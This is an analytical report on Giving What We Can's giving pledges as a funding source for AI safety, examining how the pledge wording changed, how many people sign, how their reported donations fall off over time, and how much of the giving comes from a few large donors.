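# Giving What We Can and other pledge communities as donors to AI safety

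## What the pledges are and how AI risk became one of their causes

Giving What We Can (GWWC) is a charity that asks people to pledge part of their income, usually a tenth, to the organisations that can do the most good with it. It started in Oxford in 2009 and is part of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to look for the best ways to help others. For its first few years, the pledge covered only poverty in developing countries. Signatories can now also fulfil it by funding AI safety, which is research and policy work meant to stop advanced AI systems from causing a catastrophe.

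### What a pledger promises

The main commitment is the 10% Pledge. Pledgers publicly promise to give at least 10% of their income until they retire. In August 2026, Giving What We Can's sign-up page, *The 10% Pledge*, listed 11,153 pledgers in 118 countries. Someone who earns $60,000 a year from age 30 to 65 would be promising at least $210,000 in total.

Members complete the pledge when they retire, according to Giving What We Can's *Is the Pledge until retirement or for the rest of your life?*, although many plan to keep giving. People can also pledge a share of their wealth, for which GWWC suggests 2.5%. GWWC's *How often should members donate?* allows members to give less in one year and more later, or to bunch gifts to save tax, so a low figure in one year doesn't prove that someone has broken the pledge.

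Pledgers choose who receives their money. The pledge asks them to give it to organisations that "can most effectively use it to improve the lives of others". Hutchinson (2014), writing for GWWC in *Should Giving What We Can change its Pledge?*, pointed out that most people already think their charity is effective, whereas a pledger must believe that theirs is the most effective. Under Giving What We Can's *What organisations or charities ‘count’ towards a giving pledge?*, the only test is whether the pledger sincerely believes this, so lobbying groups and groups not yet registered as charities can count. Some members have given their pledge money directly to individuals with a research project. This flexibility suits AI safety, where some of the work is advocacy and some researchers work alone on small grants.

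The pledges are not legally binding. Giving What We Can's *Pledge to give* describes a pledge as "enforced solely by your own conscience", and a pledger who wants to leave fills in a form. Reporting is also voluntary. Every year GWWC asks members to enter their donations and income on a personal dashboard. Members who would rather not give the details can just confirm whether they kept the pledge, according to GWWC's *How do you keep track of whether I follow through*. Gifts made through GWWC's own donation platform appear on the dashboard automatically, but other gifts appear only if the donor enters them. A pledger can therefore keep the pledge in full by paying an independent AI researcher by bank transfer, but the payment won't appear in GWWC's records unless the pledger logs it.

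The Trial Pledge is smaller and shorter, and the signatory chooses both the share of income and a period between six months and five years. In the site menu on *How Rich Am I?*, Giving What We Can suggests starting with 1% for a year, or $600 on the same $60,000 salary. A single total of Trial Pledges and 10% Pledges would therefore mix very different sums of money. People who take the Further Pledge give away everything above a living allowance that they set themselves, and 22 had taken it by August 2026. Companies can pledge a tenth of their profits.

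### How a pledge against poverty came to cover AI

In 2009 Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, decided to give away a large part of his income and found that some friends and colleagues wanted to do something similar. That November he launched Giving What We Can (GWWC) with his wife Bernadette Young, who was training as a physician, and William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher. By GWWC's count, it had 23 members at the launch, including the philosopher Peter Singer and the development economists Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster. Within a year it had 64 members, whose promised donations it put at $21 million. Volunteers ran the organisation until the summer of 2012.

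Those early members signed a narrower pledge than the present one. *GWWC Pledge History* (jefftk, 2023), by a blogger married to a former GWWC president, dates the changes as closely as the Internet Archive's saved copies of the pledge allow.

| In use | What the money is for | Would a gift to AI safety count? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Until spring 2014 | "fight poverty in developing countries" | Hardly |
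| From spring 2014 | "help people in developing countries, now and in the years to come" | Yes, if the pledger thinks it the best way to help people there |
| From the winter of 2014–15 | "improve the lives of others, now and in the years to come" | Yes, if the pledger thinks it the best way to help anyone |

The last change, made between 27 November 2014 and 7 January 2015, is the best known because it opened the pledge to every cause. The earlier edit, which extended the text to people "in the years to come", mattered at least as much for AI risk. After that edit, a member could argue that preventing a global disaster was the best thing anyone could do for the developing world. jefftk reads the edit the same way and found no public discussion of it from the time.

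GWWC's own account is consistent with this. When Hutchinson proposed the broader wording publicly in October 2014, she wrote that it would probably make no difference to people who wanted to safeguard the future, since the pledge already covered future people and some members already held that view. Donors to animal charities were the ones who stood to gain. In the comments on her post, someone replying for GWWC gave donations to the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that worked on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival), as an example of what existing members might choose.

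The case for the change was based on the growth of effective altruism. Singer and MacAskill each had a book coming out, and GWWC's staff feared that as the movement grew, the idea would become too diluted to change what people did. A single concrete action, giving 10%, would guard against that if people who supported different causes could all take it. GWWC considered offering a second, cause-neutral pledge alongside the old one but decided against it, partly because an earlier extra pledge, Give More Tomorrow, had mostly confused people.

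Two of the objections directly concern AI safety. A commenter named Gregory argued that almost every morally serious person approves of helping the very poor, while existential risk and animal welfare have much less common-sense support. In Gregory's view, GWWC would be using a reputation earned on poverty to promote other causes, and the fight against poverty might survive only as a façade. Another commenter noticed that several people who welcomed the new wording said, in effect, that they would sign and go on giving as they already did. Such signatures add members without adding money. This problem persists, since a donor who worried about AI before hearing of GWWC might have funded AI safety anyway.

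Hutchinson answered the worry about poverty by promising that GWWC would keep its focus and continue to evaluate only poverty charities (a term it stretched to include climate charities). That arrangement lasted a little over two years. In 2016, GWWC merged its operations into its parent charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism, as Giving What We Can (2017) told its donors. In March 2017, the parent ended the charity research that had begun inside GWWC. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA update, February 2017* (2017) explains that the team had moved less money from wealthy donors than it had hoped, and that its expertise overlapped too much with that of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and the Open Philanthropy Project, a large grantmaker.

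The Centre had replaced its own research with a new platform, EA Funds, which Giving What We Can's *Introducing EA Funds* recommended to members. EA Funds' *Why donate to Effective Altruism Funds?* describes four funds among which donors could divide a gift. They covered global health and development, animal welfare, the long-term future, and the effective altruism community. The Long-Term Future Fund later focused particularly on risks from advanced AI. In 2014 the pledge had merely permitted gifts to this cause, but from 2017 GWWC was recommending a platform through which any member could make them.

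By March 2022 GWWC was open about having broadened its focus. In the University of Oxford's *Oxford-based charity receives more than $2.5 billion in pledges*, Julian Hazell, who worked at GWWC, said that since 2014 it had expanded from global health to animal welfare and the long-term future. Gregory was therefore right that GWWC would not remain focused only on poverty. There is less clear evidence of the feared loss of appeal. Membership grew from 300 in January 2013 to more than 7,000 in 2022, though nobody knows how many people would have joined if GWWC had kept its focus on poverty.

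The organisation's most recent change was to its legal status. On 31 August 2024, Giving What We Can (2024) announced that it had left Effective Ventures, the British and American charities that had run it as a project, and now had its own legal entities in both countries. Its mission stayed the same, but it gained control over its governance and costs.

### Where AI sits among the recommended causes

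Giving What We Can (GWWC) recommends giving in three cause areas: global health and wellbeing, animal welfare, and global catastrophic risks. It does not rank them and leaves the choice to the donor. GWWC describes a cause area as a collection of causes that offers promising opportunities to donors with a variety of values and starting assumptions. It drew on research by Open Philanthropy and the Global Priorities Institute, among others, to choose the three. GWWC also calls climate change promising but does not include it as a recommended area.

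Giving What We Can groups AI with pandemics and nuclear war under global catastrophic risks, and its pooled fund for the area, the *Risks and Resilience Fund*, covers all of them. Some donors to the area want to prevent human extinction for the sake of future generations. Others think a catastrophe within the next few decades is likely enough, and preventable enough, that working against it is the best way to help people who are alive now. The grouping makes support for AI safety harder to measure, because a gift that GWWC records under global catastrophic risks may fund vaccine policy.

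The sums for AI safety can be small compared with those for other causes. On its sign-up page, Giving What We Can describes what could be funded if the richest 1% of people gave a tenth of their income for two years, $3.6 trillion in all. In this scenario, pandemic prevention gets $297 billion and AI safety gets $1.5 billion, about 0.04% of the total. GWWC describes even this as a dramatic increase in AI safety funding.

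AI safety organisations spend donations mostly on paying researchers to study how to make AI systems reliable and how to test them, and analysts and advocates to work on the rules for developing them. Some grants are small. Around the start of 2024, the Long-Term Future Fund gave one researcher $6,000 for a month-long review of the literature on how language models learn from examples in their prompts, and another $62,150 to test debate, a technique for supervising AI systems, on simple mathematics problems.

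### Why GWWC prefers funds to single charities

Few pledgers could judge whether that debate experiment deserved $62,150. GWWC therefore recommends grantmaking funds, in which many donors pool their money and specialists decide which organisations or individuals receive grants. Giving What We Can's *Why we recommend using expert-led charitable funds* (2022) compares these to actively managed investment funds, and GWWC thinks the case for using experts is stronger in charity. If share prices already reflect what investors know, an expert can hardly beat a random choice of shares. Charities have no equivalent price, and the best may do at least ten times as much good as a typical one in the same field, so choosing them skilfully can make a much bigger difference. Most of the charitable funds GWWC recommended at the time also charged no fee.

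The other part of the argument is coordination. A hundred donors acting separately may all support the same organisation in December and not in June, without knowing how much it needs. A fund manager can ask the organisation what it needs, pay the money when it can be used, and then track what happens to it. Longview Philanthropy (2025), a grantmaker and adviser to large donors, makes much the same case for delegating to specialists, though it has an interest in the conclusion because it runs such funds itself. GWWC accepts that donors may do better alone if they have real expertise or access to an opportunity that funds cannot support, such as a political campaign.

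For global catastrophic risks, GWWC goes further and recommends only funds, not individual charities. It reasons that the field changes quickly and that its results are harder to measure than those of other areas, which makes a specialist's knowledge more valuable. That is plausible, but the difficulty of measuring results also makes it hard for donors to tell whether a fund's managers chose well. An evaluator of malaria charities can estimate deaths prevented and check the estimate later, whereas nobody can count the AI catastrophes that a grant prevented. Donors therefore depend heavily on whoever vets the funds, a job that GWWC took on in 2023. Both outside funds that it had approved in this area are closing in 2026, and Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* sets out a search for replacements.

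### From a signature to a grant

Signing the pledge does not guarantee money for AI safety. Signers are expected to give for decades, but nothing except their own conscience compels them to. They may choose malaria nets or animal welfare, which fulfil the pledge equally well. If they choose global catastrophic risks and follow GWWC's advice, their money goes into a fund whose managers decide how to divide it among work on AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons. GWWC can count signatures directly, but it knows of donations only when they pass through its platform or donors report them.

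## The pledge register: how many people have signed

Giving What We Can (GWWC) publishes a running total of its pledgers along with their names. On 16 November 2026, *A powerful community of effective givers* listed 11,476 pledgers in 122 countries, including the few people with a Further Pledge. Another 1,819 people had a Trial Pledge under way, and 5,694 had finished one. GWWC compares the list to a petition in *Why are the names of pledged members made public?* It hopes the names will inspire others to join, and it thinks that being open about giving helps members keep their promise.

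Giving What We Can had 10,574 pledgers on 12 January 2026 and gained 902 over the next ten months. The total rose by fewer than three a day until the end of August, when it stood at 11,207. Growth sped up in November, when the total went from 11,409 on the 10th to 11,476 six days later, a gain of about eleven a day.

GWWC wants about 1,500 people to sign in 2026. If resignations continued at their recent rate of about 50 a year, some 950 people signed between mid-January and mid-November. GWWC would then need roughly 550 more by the end of December, less the number who signed in the first days of January. It can get close only if the mid-November pace lasts six more weeks.

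### New pledges by year

Giving What We Can published the code behind its evaluation of 2023 and 2024, and the output includes a count of 10% Pledges by the year they began.

| Year the pledge began | New 10% Pledges | Median age at pledging |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2009 | 33 | 29.0 |
| 2010 | 37 | 25.6 |
| 2011 | 98 | 24.7 |
| 2012 | 102 | 24.9 |
| 2013 | 117 | 24.2 |
| 2014 | 399 | 23.7 |
| 2015 | 687 | 24.5 |
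| 2016 | 979 | 24.5 |
| 2017 | 920 | 25.2 |
| 2018 | 618 | 25.0 |
| 2019 | 533 | 26.0 |
| 2020 | 1,043 | 27.8 |
| 2021 | 1,231 | 27.9 |
| 2022 | 1,520 | 28.6 |
| 2023 | 584 | 26.8 |
| 2024 | 790 | 27.4 |

The number of new GWWC pledges per year has grown quickly twice and fallen after each rise. It rose more than eightfold between 2013 and 2016, then fell for three years. It nearly tripled between 2019 and 2022, then dropped by 62% in one year. About 1,080 people signed in 2025, only a tenth more than in 2016.

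The first of these surges began around the time GWWC broadened the pledge beyond poverty, though the timing doesn't prove that the new wording caused it. Only 387 of the 9,691 pledges made by the end of 2024 date from before 2014, so well over nine in ten pledgers signed a version that they could fulfil by funding AI safety.

GWWC's other reports give slightly higher figures for the same years because they count pledges by the date they enter its database, normally the day someone signs, while the table counts them by start date. A pledge signed in late December 2024 that starts in January counts towards 2025 in the table but 2024 in the other reports. For 2023 and 2024 together, there were 1,374 new pledges by start date and 1,450 by entry date.

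The growth rate depends on which count is used for 2024. Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation* reports that new 10% Pledges grew by 24% in 2025, which implies that about 870 people signed in 2024. Comparing the 1,080 signatures in 2025 with the table's 790 for 2024 gives 37%.

### Why pledges fell in 2023

GWWC researcher Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can’s 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, reports that new pledges fell from about 1,200 a year in 2020–2022 to about 700 a year in 2023–2024. GWWC's annual costs rose over the same period to about two and a half times their earlier level, partly because it was becoming independent, so a shortage of money is unlikely to have caused the drop.

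Whitfield attributes the fall partly to slower growth in the effective altruism movement, from which GWWC draws many of its members. He also points out that GWWC only began to focus on winning new pledges in early 2024. That helps explain why numbers picked up in 2024, but it explains the fall less well, because GWWC had not made pledges its priority in 2022 either, and 2022 was its best year. The slowdown in the wider movement is a more convincing explanation, and it suggests that GWWC's growth depends heavily on events outside its control.

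On 10 April 2025, Giving What We Can announced a new strategy and the end of ten of its initiatives. It set a long-term goal of 1 million pledgers who together give $3 billion a year. It described this as about 100 times its scale at the time, and pointed out that the goal would require only 1% of the world's richest 1% to pledge. It planned to test digital marketing, press coverage, partnerships with like-minded organisations and direct outreach to potential pledgers.

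According to *Announcing our 2026 strategy* (2026) by Giving What We Can (GWWC), partnerships and pledge booths at effective altruism conferences together produced about 30% of new pledges in 2025. The core staff grew from 10 to 16. For 2026, GWWC planned booths at other events, partnerships with well-known supporters such as the musician José González, and long videos modelled on AI in Context, a video channel about AI. It is concentrating on the United States and Britain.

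The conference booths probably matter most for AI safety, because AI is a regular subject at these events and people who sign there are likely to know the case for funding it. Some of them would have given anyway, though. GWWC has decided not to organise donor groups around particular causes, so it isn't recruiting people specifically to fund AI safety.

### The growth needed for a million pledgers

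Giving What We Can (GWWC) says its plans for 2026 put it on course to reach 1 million pledgers by 2040. Its target of 40% growth for the year applies to the number of people who sign each year, according to Max Klijnstra, its chief growth officer. The total number of pledgers is growing much more slowly, by about 10% a year. Klijnstra was replying to a comment on *GWWC’s 2026 strategy* (2026), the version of the plan posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. The commenter, Vasco Grilo, had called 40% a year until 2040 very ambitious compared with 2018–2022, though he noted that GWWC now has far more staff.

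Suppose that GWWC keeps up 40% growth in signatures every year and that nobody ever leaves. Starting from 10,574 pledgers in January 2026 and 1,080 signatures in 2025, the total after *n* years would be:

10,574 + 1,080 × (1.4 + 1.4² + … + 1.4ⁿ)

| Year | New pledges that year | Total at the end of the year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | 1,500 | 12,100 |
| 2028 | 3,000 | 17,200 |
| 2030 | 5,800 | 27,100 |
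| 2035 | 31,200 | 116,000 |
| 2040 | 168,000 | 595,000 |

On these assumptions, GWWC would have about 595,000 pledgers at the end of 2040 and would pass a million in 2042. To reach a million by the end of 2040, the number of new signatures each year would have to grow by about 46% a year for fifteen years. The total number of pledgers would then grow by an average of about 35% a year, since 10,574 × 1.354¹⁵ is about 1 million.

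GWWC has grown this fast before, but not for long. New pledges rose by an average of 42% a year between 2019 and 2022, from a low starting point, then collapsed in 2023. The target of 1,500 for 2026 would only match the record set in 2022. Klijnstra acknowledged this and said much of the staff's time was going into systems and experiments meant to make faster growth possible later.

GWWC's nearer target of more than 20,000 pledgers by the end of 2028 is also demanding, since 40% growth would bring it to about 17,200. GWWC could close most of the gap by counting Trial Pledges. Otherwise, signatures would have to grow considerably faster than planned.

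To meet the goal, donations would have to grow about sixtyfold, while the number of pledgers would have to grow nearly a hundredfold. Giving What We Can's *August News* (2025) reports that pledgers gave more than $50 million in 2024, or roughly $5,000 for each person who then had a 10% Pledge. A million people giving $3 billion would give $3,000 each, which is a tenth of a $30,000 income. GWWC could therefore reach $3 billion even if new members earned less than present ones, or if some of them left.

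### Who signs

Pledgers are young, with an average age of 28.9 at the start of 10% Pledges that began between 2009 and 2024. Giving What We Can left out ages below 16 and above 100 because a few entries, such as 0 and 115, were plainly wrong. The median is lower than the average in every year because a small number of people sign much later in life. Signatories have become somewhat older. In the mid-2010s half were under 25, so many must have been students or in their first jobs. The median for 2023 and 2024 together was 27.2. People who take the Trial Pledge are about two years older on average than those who take the 10% Pledge.

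Someone who signs at 29 and retires at 65 has 36 years of giving ahead, and most people's incomes rise during much of that time. A pledger who starts on a salary of $40,000 owes $4,000 a year at first and $10,000 a year once the salary reaches $100,000. More than half of the pledges in the table began in 2020 or later, so a large share of GWWC's members are probably still in their thirties. If they keep their pledges, GWWC's pledgers could give much more in the 2030s and 2040s than they do now, even if nobody else signed.

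That long horizon suits some causes better than others. A malaria charity will probably still have a use for the money in 2050. A donor who expects the most dangerous AI systems to arrive within ten years would count only the first ten of those 36 years, when pledgers usually earn least. Young pledgers also have a lot of time to change their minds, and a 24-year-old with no mortgage or children can't know how giving away a tenth of their income will feel at 40.

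### Who leaves

Very few pledgers formally resign. In 2023 and 2024, 103 of the 10% Pledges ended and 1,450 new ones began. GWWC had roughly 9,000 pledgers in those years, so it was losing fewer than 0.6% of them a year. At that rate, more than four in five would still be pledgers after 35 years. It is very unlikely that so many people would keep a voluntary promise of this size for that long, so most of those who stop giving probably never formally resign.

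Other figures also suggest that few people resign. Of the 8,901 pledges that began between 2009 and 2023, all but 214 were still on GWWC's active list when it ran its analysis in 2025. The figure of 214 slightly overstates how many people left, because it includes a few donors who averaged more than $1 million a year and were omitted from the analysis. The 2022 intake had lost 52 of its 1,520 members, the most of any year.

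GWWC's use of "active" can mislead. In *A big milestone*, Giving What We Can (2025) announced that it had reached 10,000 pledgers. The 10,000th, who posts as zeshen, replied that their membership number was 10,294, because 294 earlier entries were cancellations, duplicates and the like. As zeshen understood it, an active pledger is anyone who has not cancelled, whether or not they give. The numbered public list still includes Peter Eckersley, one of the first members, with a note that he died in 2022.

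In 2023 and 2024, people started 1,259 Trial Pledges while 1,325 ended, so the active total fell. Of the 4,892 Trial Pledges that began between 2014 and 2023 and had ended by the close of 2024, about 10% belonged to people who later took the larger 10% Pledge. People who lose interest drop out of the count of active Trial Pledges within five years at most, but they can remain in the count of 10% Pledges for decades.

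The public list gives each member's name and the month they joined, but not whether they still give or to which cause. The 11,476 names are therefore an upper limit on the number of people now keeping a lifetime pledge with GWWC. In early 2026, GWWC could see the donations of only about 30% of its pledgers.

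## Donation records: how many pledgers keep giving

Most pledgers record a donation with Giving What We Can (GWWC) in their first year, but only about 30% do so five years after signing. Those who still record donations give at least as much as before, and a few of them give very large sums. The records omit some gifts and include others that may never have happened, so 30% is a rough estimate of how many people keep their pledge.

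### How a gift enters the records

GWWC can verify gifts made through its own platform, but for all others it relies on what pledgers enter on their dashboards. Until recently, a recurring entry, such as $200 a month, kept repeating until the pledger cancelled it. Someone who stopped giving in 2021 but forgot to cancel the entry would still have looked like a donor in 2023. Whitfield estimates that such recurring entries made up about 20% of the pledge donations recorded for 2023 and 2024. GWWC now counts them only if the pledger has confirmed them within the past 12 months. It has not corrected the older data, and Whitfield expects that a correction would lower the share of pledgers who appear to keep giving.

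A pledger counts as recording in a given year if the database holds any gift from them for that year. Someone who earns $60,000 and logs $50 therefore counts the same as someone who logs $6,000. Members can enter their income, but GWWC doesn't verify it, so the recording rate can't show how many people gave a tenth. It can also miss pledgers who combine two years' gifts into one.

### How fast recording falls

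Giving What We Can grouped 10% Pledgers by the year their pledges began and calculated the share of each group who recorded a gift in each year after signing.

| Year the pledge began | Pledgers | First year | 1 year on | 3 years on | 5 years on | 7 years on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2011 | 94 | 63% | 64% | 54% | 33% | 30% |
| 2016 | 960 | 48% | 35% | 33% | 30% | 27% |
| 2018 | 605 | 58% | 41% | 31% | 23% | – |
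| 2020 | 1,018 | 71% | 51% | 37% | – | – |
| 2022 | 1,468 | 63% | 43% | – | – | – |

The share of 2011 signers who kept giving declined little for several years, then fell to 33% in the fifth year after signing and was still 30% in the twelfth. In the later, larger groups in the table, the share began falling immediately, most steeply between the first and second years. The figures exclude anyone who formally resigned, but so few people resign that including them would change little.

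The share of pledgers who record donations in their first year is a poor guide to the share who do so later. Among people who signed between 2014 and 2019, the first-year share ranged from 46% to 64%, depending on the year they signed. Three years later, it was between 31% and 33% for every signing year. In the comments on *GWWC Reporting Attrition Visualization* (2023), a blog post about the data, Luke Freeman of GWWC attributed the higher first-year figures to more new pledgers making their first gifts through GWWC's platform, which records them automatically. If he is right, those figures partly reflect more complete records.

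Another commenter, Sam Elder, noticed that whether members recorded gifts seemed to depend on the calendar year as well as on how long they had been members. The numbers support this. Of the people who signed between 2009 and 2013, 187 recorded a gift in the pledge year that began in 2015 and only 142 did in the next, a drop of 24%, compared with 9% the year before and 6% the year after. This drop also accounts for most of the 2011 group's fall, from 50% to 33% in a single year.

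A change in how GWWC collected reports, or in how persistently it followed up with members, is a more likely explanation for the drop in recorded giving than people who had joined at different times all stopping at once. GWWC merged its operations into the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2016, which may have contributed, though nobody has shown this.

### Whether the decline ever stops

In an April 2023 post, Jeff Kaufman, the blogger who traced the changes in the pledge's wording, charted an earlier version of GWWC's figures, giving more visual weight to the larger groups. People who signed from about 2015 onwards fell away faster than earlier members. He estimated that the decline slowed after the first few years to roughly 2–6% a year, depending on when the initial drop is considered over.

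Kaufman also raised this with GWWC in the comments on *GWWC's 2020–2022 impact evaluation (executive summary)*. GWWC had told him that recording seemed to level off at about 30%. After seeing his charts, it accepted that there was no clear plateau and said it would be interesting to see later data.

Two years later, Whitfield nevertheless fitted a curve that does level off. He used people who signed between 2013 and 2023, and estimated the share who record a gift *t* years after signing as:

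27.8% + (59.4% − 27.8%) × 0.52ᵗ

The curve starts at 59% in the first year, falls to 44% a year later and reaches 29% after five years. It then levels off towards a floor of 27.8%. The curve fits the data closely on average, but he had only about ten years of data to project 35 years of giving. He acknowledged that he had not rigorously compared it with other kinds of curve, and that the share might drop again later.

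The floor already looks too high. In the latest year for which GWWC published figures, every group that signed between 2014 and 2018 was below it:

| Year the pledge began | Years since signing | Share recording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 | 9 | 26.4% |
| 2015 | 8 | 26.7% |
| 2016 | 7 | 26.9% |
| 2017 | 6 | 25.7% |
| 2018 | 5 | 23.5% |

Some of these figures may rise a little, since pledgers sometimes record gifts long after making them, but the trend still supports Kaufman. Among people who signed in 2014, the number recording donations fell from 117 in the fifth year after signing to 104 in the ninth, or about 3% a year. Among those who signed in 2016, it fell by about 5% a year between the fifth year and the seventh.

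Giving What We Can has since found, in its evaluation of 2025, that pledgers drop out faster than it had estimated.

The projections differ widely over a whole career. If 29% of pledgers still record gifts after five years and that share then shrinks by 2% a year, 16% will still be recording gifts 34 years after signing. The share would be 7% if it shrank by 5% a year, and 28% on GWWC's curve. Over the first ten years the three projections stay much closer, reaching 26%, 22% and 28% in year ten. A donor who thinks AI safety needs money mainly in the next decade therefore has less reason to worry about which one is right.

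### Pledgers who give without reporting

Donation records can miss gifts because some people keep giving after they stop reporting. Several of them replied to *GWWC Reporting Attrition Visualization*. One had not got round to reporting for a few years. Another still made the pledged donations but didn't regard reporting as a core part of the pledge, and a third had kept the pledge for ten years but barely reported.

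A fourth preferred unusual one-off gifts over donations to registered charities, and admitted that these gifts didn't always add up to 10%. Such gifts are easy to leave off a dashboard, so the records may understate giving to independent AI safety researchers.

These replies show that some pledgers keep their pledge without recording their donations, but they don't show that many do. People who read and comment on a post about GWWC's reporting data are unusually engaged, and the thousands of pledgers GWWC no longer hears from are probably different. A small GWWC survey suggests that most of that group gave little or nothing to highly effective charities in 2023.

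Whitfield accepts that his curve would exaggerate the decline in giving if people stop reporting donations before they stop making them. Forgotten recurring entries have the opposite effect, because they make people who have stopped giving look like current donors, and nobody knows which error is bigger.

### How much the remaining donors give

The average amount given per pledger depends on how many pledgers still give and how much each of them gives. The table below compares three groups' first year with their latest year with figures, in 2024 dollars. In the last column, pledgers with no recorded gift count as having given nothing.

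| Year the pledge began | Latest year | Share recording | Average among those recording | Average across all pledgers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2011 | 12 years on | 63% → 30% | $7,170 → $42,860 | $4,500 → $12,770 |
| 2016 | 7 years on | 48% → 27% | $6,610 → $10,640 | $3,180 → $2,860 |
| 2020 | 3 years on | 71% → 37% | $7,900 → $8,910 | $5,640 → $3,260 |

In all three groups, the members who still record gifts give more on average than recording members did at the start. Among the 2011 signatories, this increase nearly tripled the whole group's average, even though more than half of those who recorded gifts at first had stopped. In the 2016 group, the increase almost made up for the members who had stopped recording. In the 2020 group, it was far too small to do so, and the whole group's average fell by 42% in three years.

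The average donation can rise even if no one gives more. Suppose four people give $2,000, $4,000, $6,000 and $20,000, an average of $8,000. If the two smallest donors stop, the average among the rest rises to $13,000, but the total falls from $32,000 to $26,000.

The early groups are also so small that one or two people can greatly change the totals. The 97 pledgers from 2012 recorded about $7.5 million in total in the ninth year after signing and $1.7 million in the tenth. One commenter on the 2020–2022 evaluation suspected that a small minority of very wealthy donors accounted for the whole increase in average giving, and asked GWWC for medians. Medians would settle the question because a few very large gifts can't change them much.

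### Why GWWC changed its mind about average giving

In its evaluation of 2020–2022, Giving What We Can reported that average recorded giving seemed to rise the longer people had been members. It called this one of its most surprising findings and wasn't confident that it would hold up. The average counted people with no recorded gifts as zeros, so bigger gifts from those who kept giving more than made up for those who stopped.

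Only early members had belonged long enough to provide figures for the later years of membership. The average for the tenth year after signing, for example, came entirely from people who joined when GWWC was tiny. If early members were unusually generous, average giving would appear to rise with years since signing even if no individual gave more.

When Whitfield studied the trend, he excluded everyone who signed before 2013 because he considered them unlike later members. He also analysed the size of gifts separately from the share of pledgers who recorded any. By then, the large groups that joined from 2020 onwards had been members for longer, and gifts from their recording members had stayed roughly level. He therefore assumed that a recording pledger gives a constant $8,491 a year, which meant that average giving declined as the share of pledgers recording donations fell. GWWC attributes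 the new result to better data and a different method, and doesn't think that recent pledgers are less committed.

*GWWC's giving multiplier*, an outside analysis by the research group CEARCH, reached a conclusion between the two. It used GWWC's data to compare giving by the year people signed and the year they gave. Each year's signers gave about the same amount year after year, because rising incomes roughly offset drop-outs. Earlier pledgers also gave more than later ones, which supports the explanation that GWWC's original finding resulted from who its long-standing members were.

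CEARCH's description fits the people who signed between 2015 and 2017, whose average giving, including zeros, ended between 15% below and 3% above its first-year level. It doesn't fit those who signed from 2019 to 2021, whose averages fell by 42% to 50% within two to four years. Unusually large first-year gifts, especially in 2021, may explain part of that fall, but the 2020 and 2021 groups are among GWWC's largest and are probably the best guide to people who sign now.

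By its 2025 evaluation, Giving What We Can (GWWC) had found that pledgers were dropping out faster than it had thought, but that those who stayed gave more over time. GWWC concluded that keeping existing pledgers had therefore become more valuable. If a pledger leaves after five years, charities lose the larger gifts that would have come later.

### Pledgers who began with a trial

Trial Pledges let some people find out whether they can live on less before they commit for life. About one in ten leads to a 10% Pledge. Giving What We Can counted 490 conversions among trials that began between 2014 and 2023, with yearly rates from 7% to 12%. In 352 of these cases, or 7% of all the trials, the person took the 10% Pledge no later than a year after the trial ended. The conversion rate has changed little from the 8.7% that Giving What We Can reported in its evaluation of 2020–2022.

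These percentages slightly understate how many people convert, because some people take several trials, often pledging a higher percentage of their income each time. Each trial counts in the total, but a person can convert only once.

According to Giving What We Can's 2025 evaluation, people who move from a trial to the 10% Pledge are much more likely to keep giving than the average pledger. That makes sense, since they have already given regularly and chosen to continue. But the trial may only filter out people who would have dropped out later. If so, asking every new pledger to start with a trial would mean fewer people sign, without making anyone more likely to keep giving. Former trial pledgers are also too few to change the overall retention rate much, since the 490 conversions equal about 5% of the 10% Pledges that had begun by the end of 2024.

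Most people who finish a trial never take the 10% Pledge. Completed trials averaged $2,205 in recorded donations, including trials with no recorded donations. Whitfield excludes anything people give after their trial ends unless they take the 10% Pledge, though he thinks it very unlikely that all the others stop giving.

### A few donors give much of the money

Giving What We Can found that 2,844 people who had signed by the end of 2022 recorded donations in 2023, worth $28.5 million in 2024 dollars. They made up 35% of the 8,116 active pledgers who had signed by then. This share was higher than the 30% typical of people five years after signing because many of the 8,116 had signed only a year or two earlier.

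| Group | Pledgers | Recorded in 2023 | Average per person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large donors whom GWWC surveyed separately | 18 | $6.2 million | $343,000 |
| Others with a recorded gift | 2,826 | $22.3 million | $7,900 |
| No recorded gift | 5,272 | $0 | $0 |

Eighteen people, fewer than 1% of those who recorded a donation, gave 22% of the money. GWWC had picked them partly for their lifetime totals, so the 18 pledgers who gave the most in 2023 may have given an even larger share.

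The $28.5 million leaves out the four pledgers who average more than $1 million a year. GWWC excluded them because it found no evidence that it had influenced their giving. That is sensible for measuring GWWC's own effect, but it understates how much pledgers give in total. The largest pledge donor of 2023 recorded about $7 million, more than the 18 large donors in the table combined.

Giving What We Can (GWWC) recorded $108.4 million in pledge donations for 2020–2022, before any exclusions. The ten largest donors gave 27% of that, an average of about $3 million each over the three years. Among all GWWC donors in that period, including those without a pledge, fewer than 1% gave half of the recorded money. In 2025, however, the largest volume of donations came from people in the $10,000–$100,000 bracket rather than from millionaires, according to GWWC.

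Because giving is this concentrated, how much money reaches AI safety in a given year can depend on a handful of people. If an average member of the group of 18 moved all their giving from malaria nets to AI safety, they would shift as much money as 43 ordinary pledgers who record their donations would by doing the same.

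## Surveys and experiments: unrecorded gifts and the effect of pledging

Giving What We Can's (GWWC's) records may omit some of its pledgers' donations and include others that they would have made without pledging. Based on surveys of its members, GWWC estimates that pledgers gave about 14% more in 2023 than they recorded, and that GWWC caused about a third of their giving. The second estimate relies on people's guesses about what they would otherwise have done. Controlled experiments would be better evidence, but the existing ones tested small gifts and had mixed results.

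### What non-recorders say they give

GWWC asked 825 pledgers whether its records of their 2023 donations were right. It chose 2023 because people often log gifts late, so more recent records are less complete. Of the pledgers with more than $25,000 recorded that year, 70% answered, compared with only 10% of those with nothing recorded. This creates a risk of non-response bias, because people who have stopped giving may not want to admit it, in which case the answers come mostly from people who still give.

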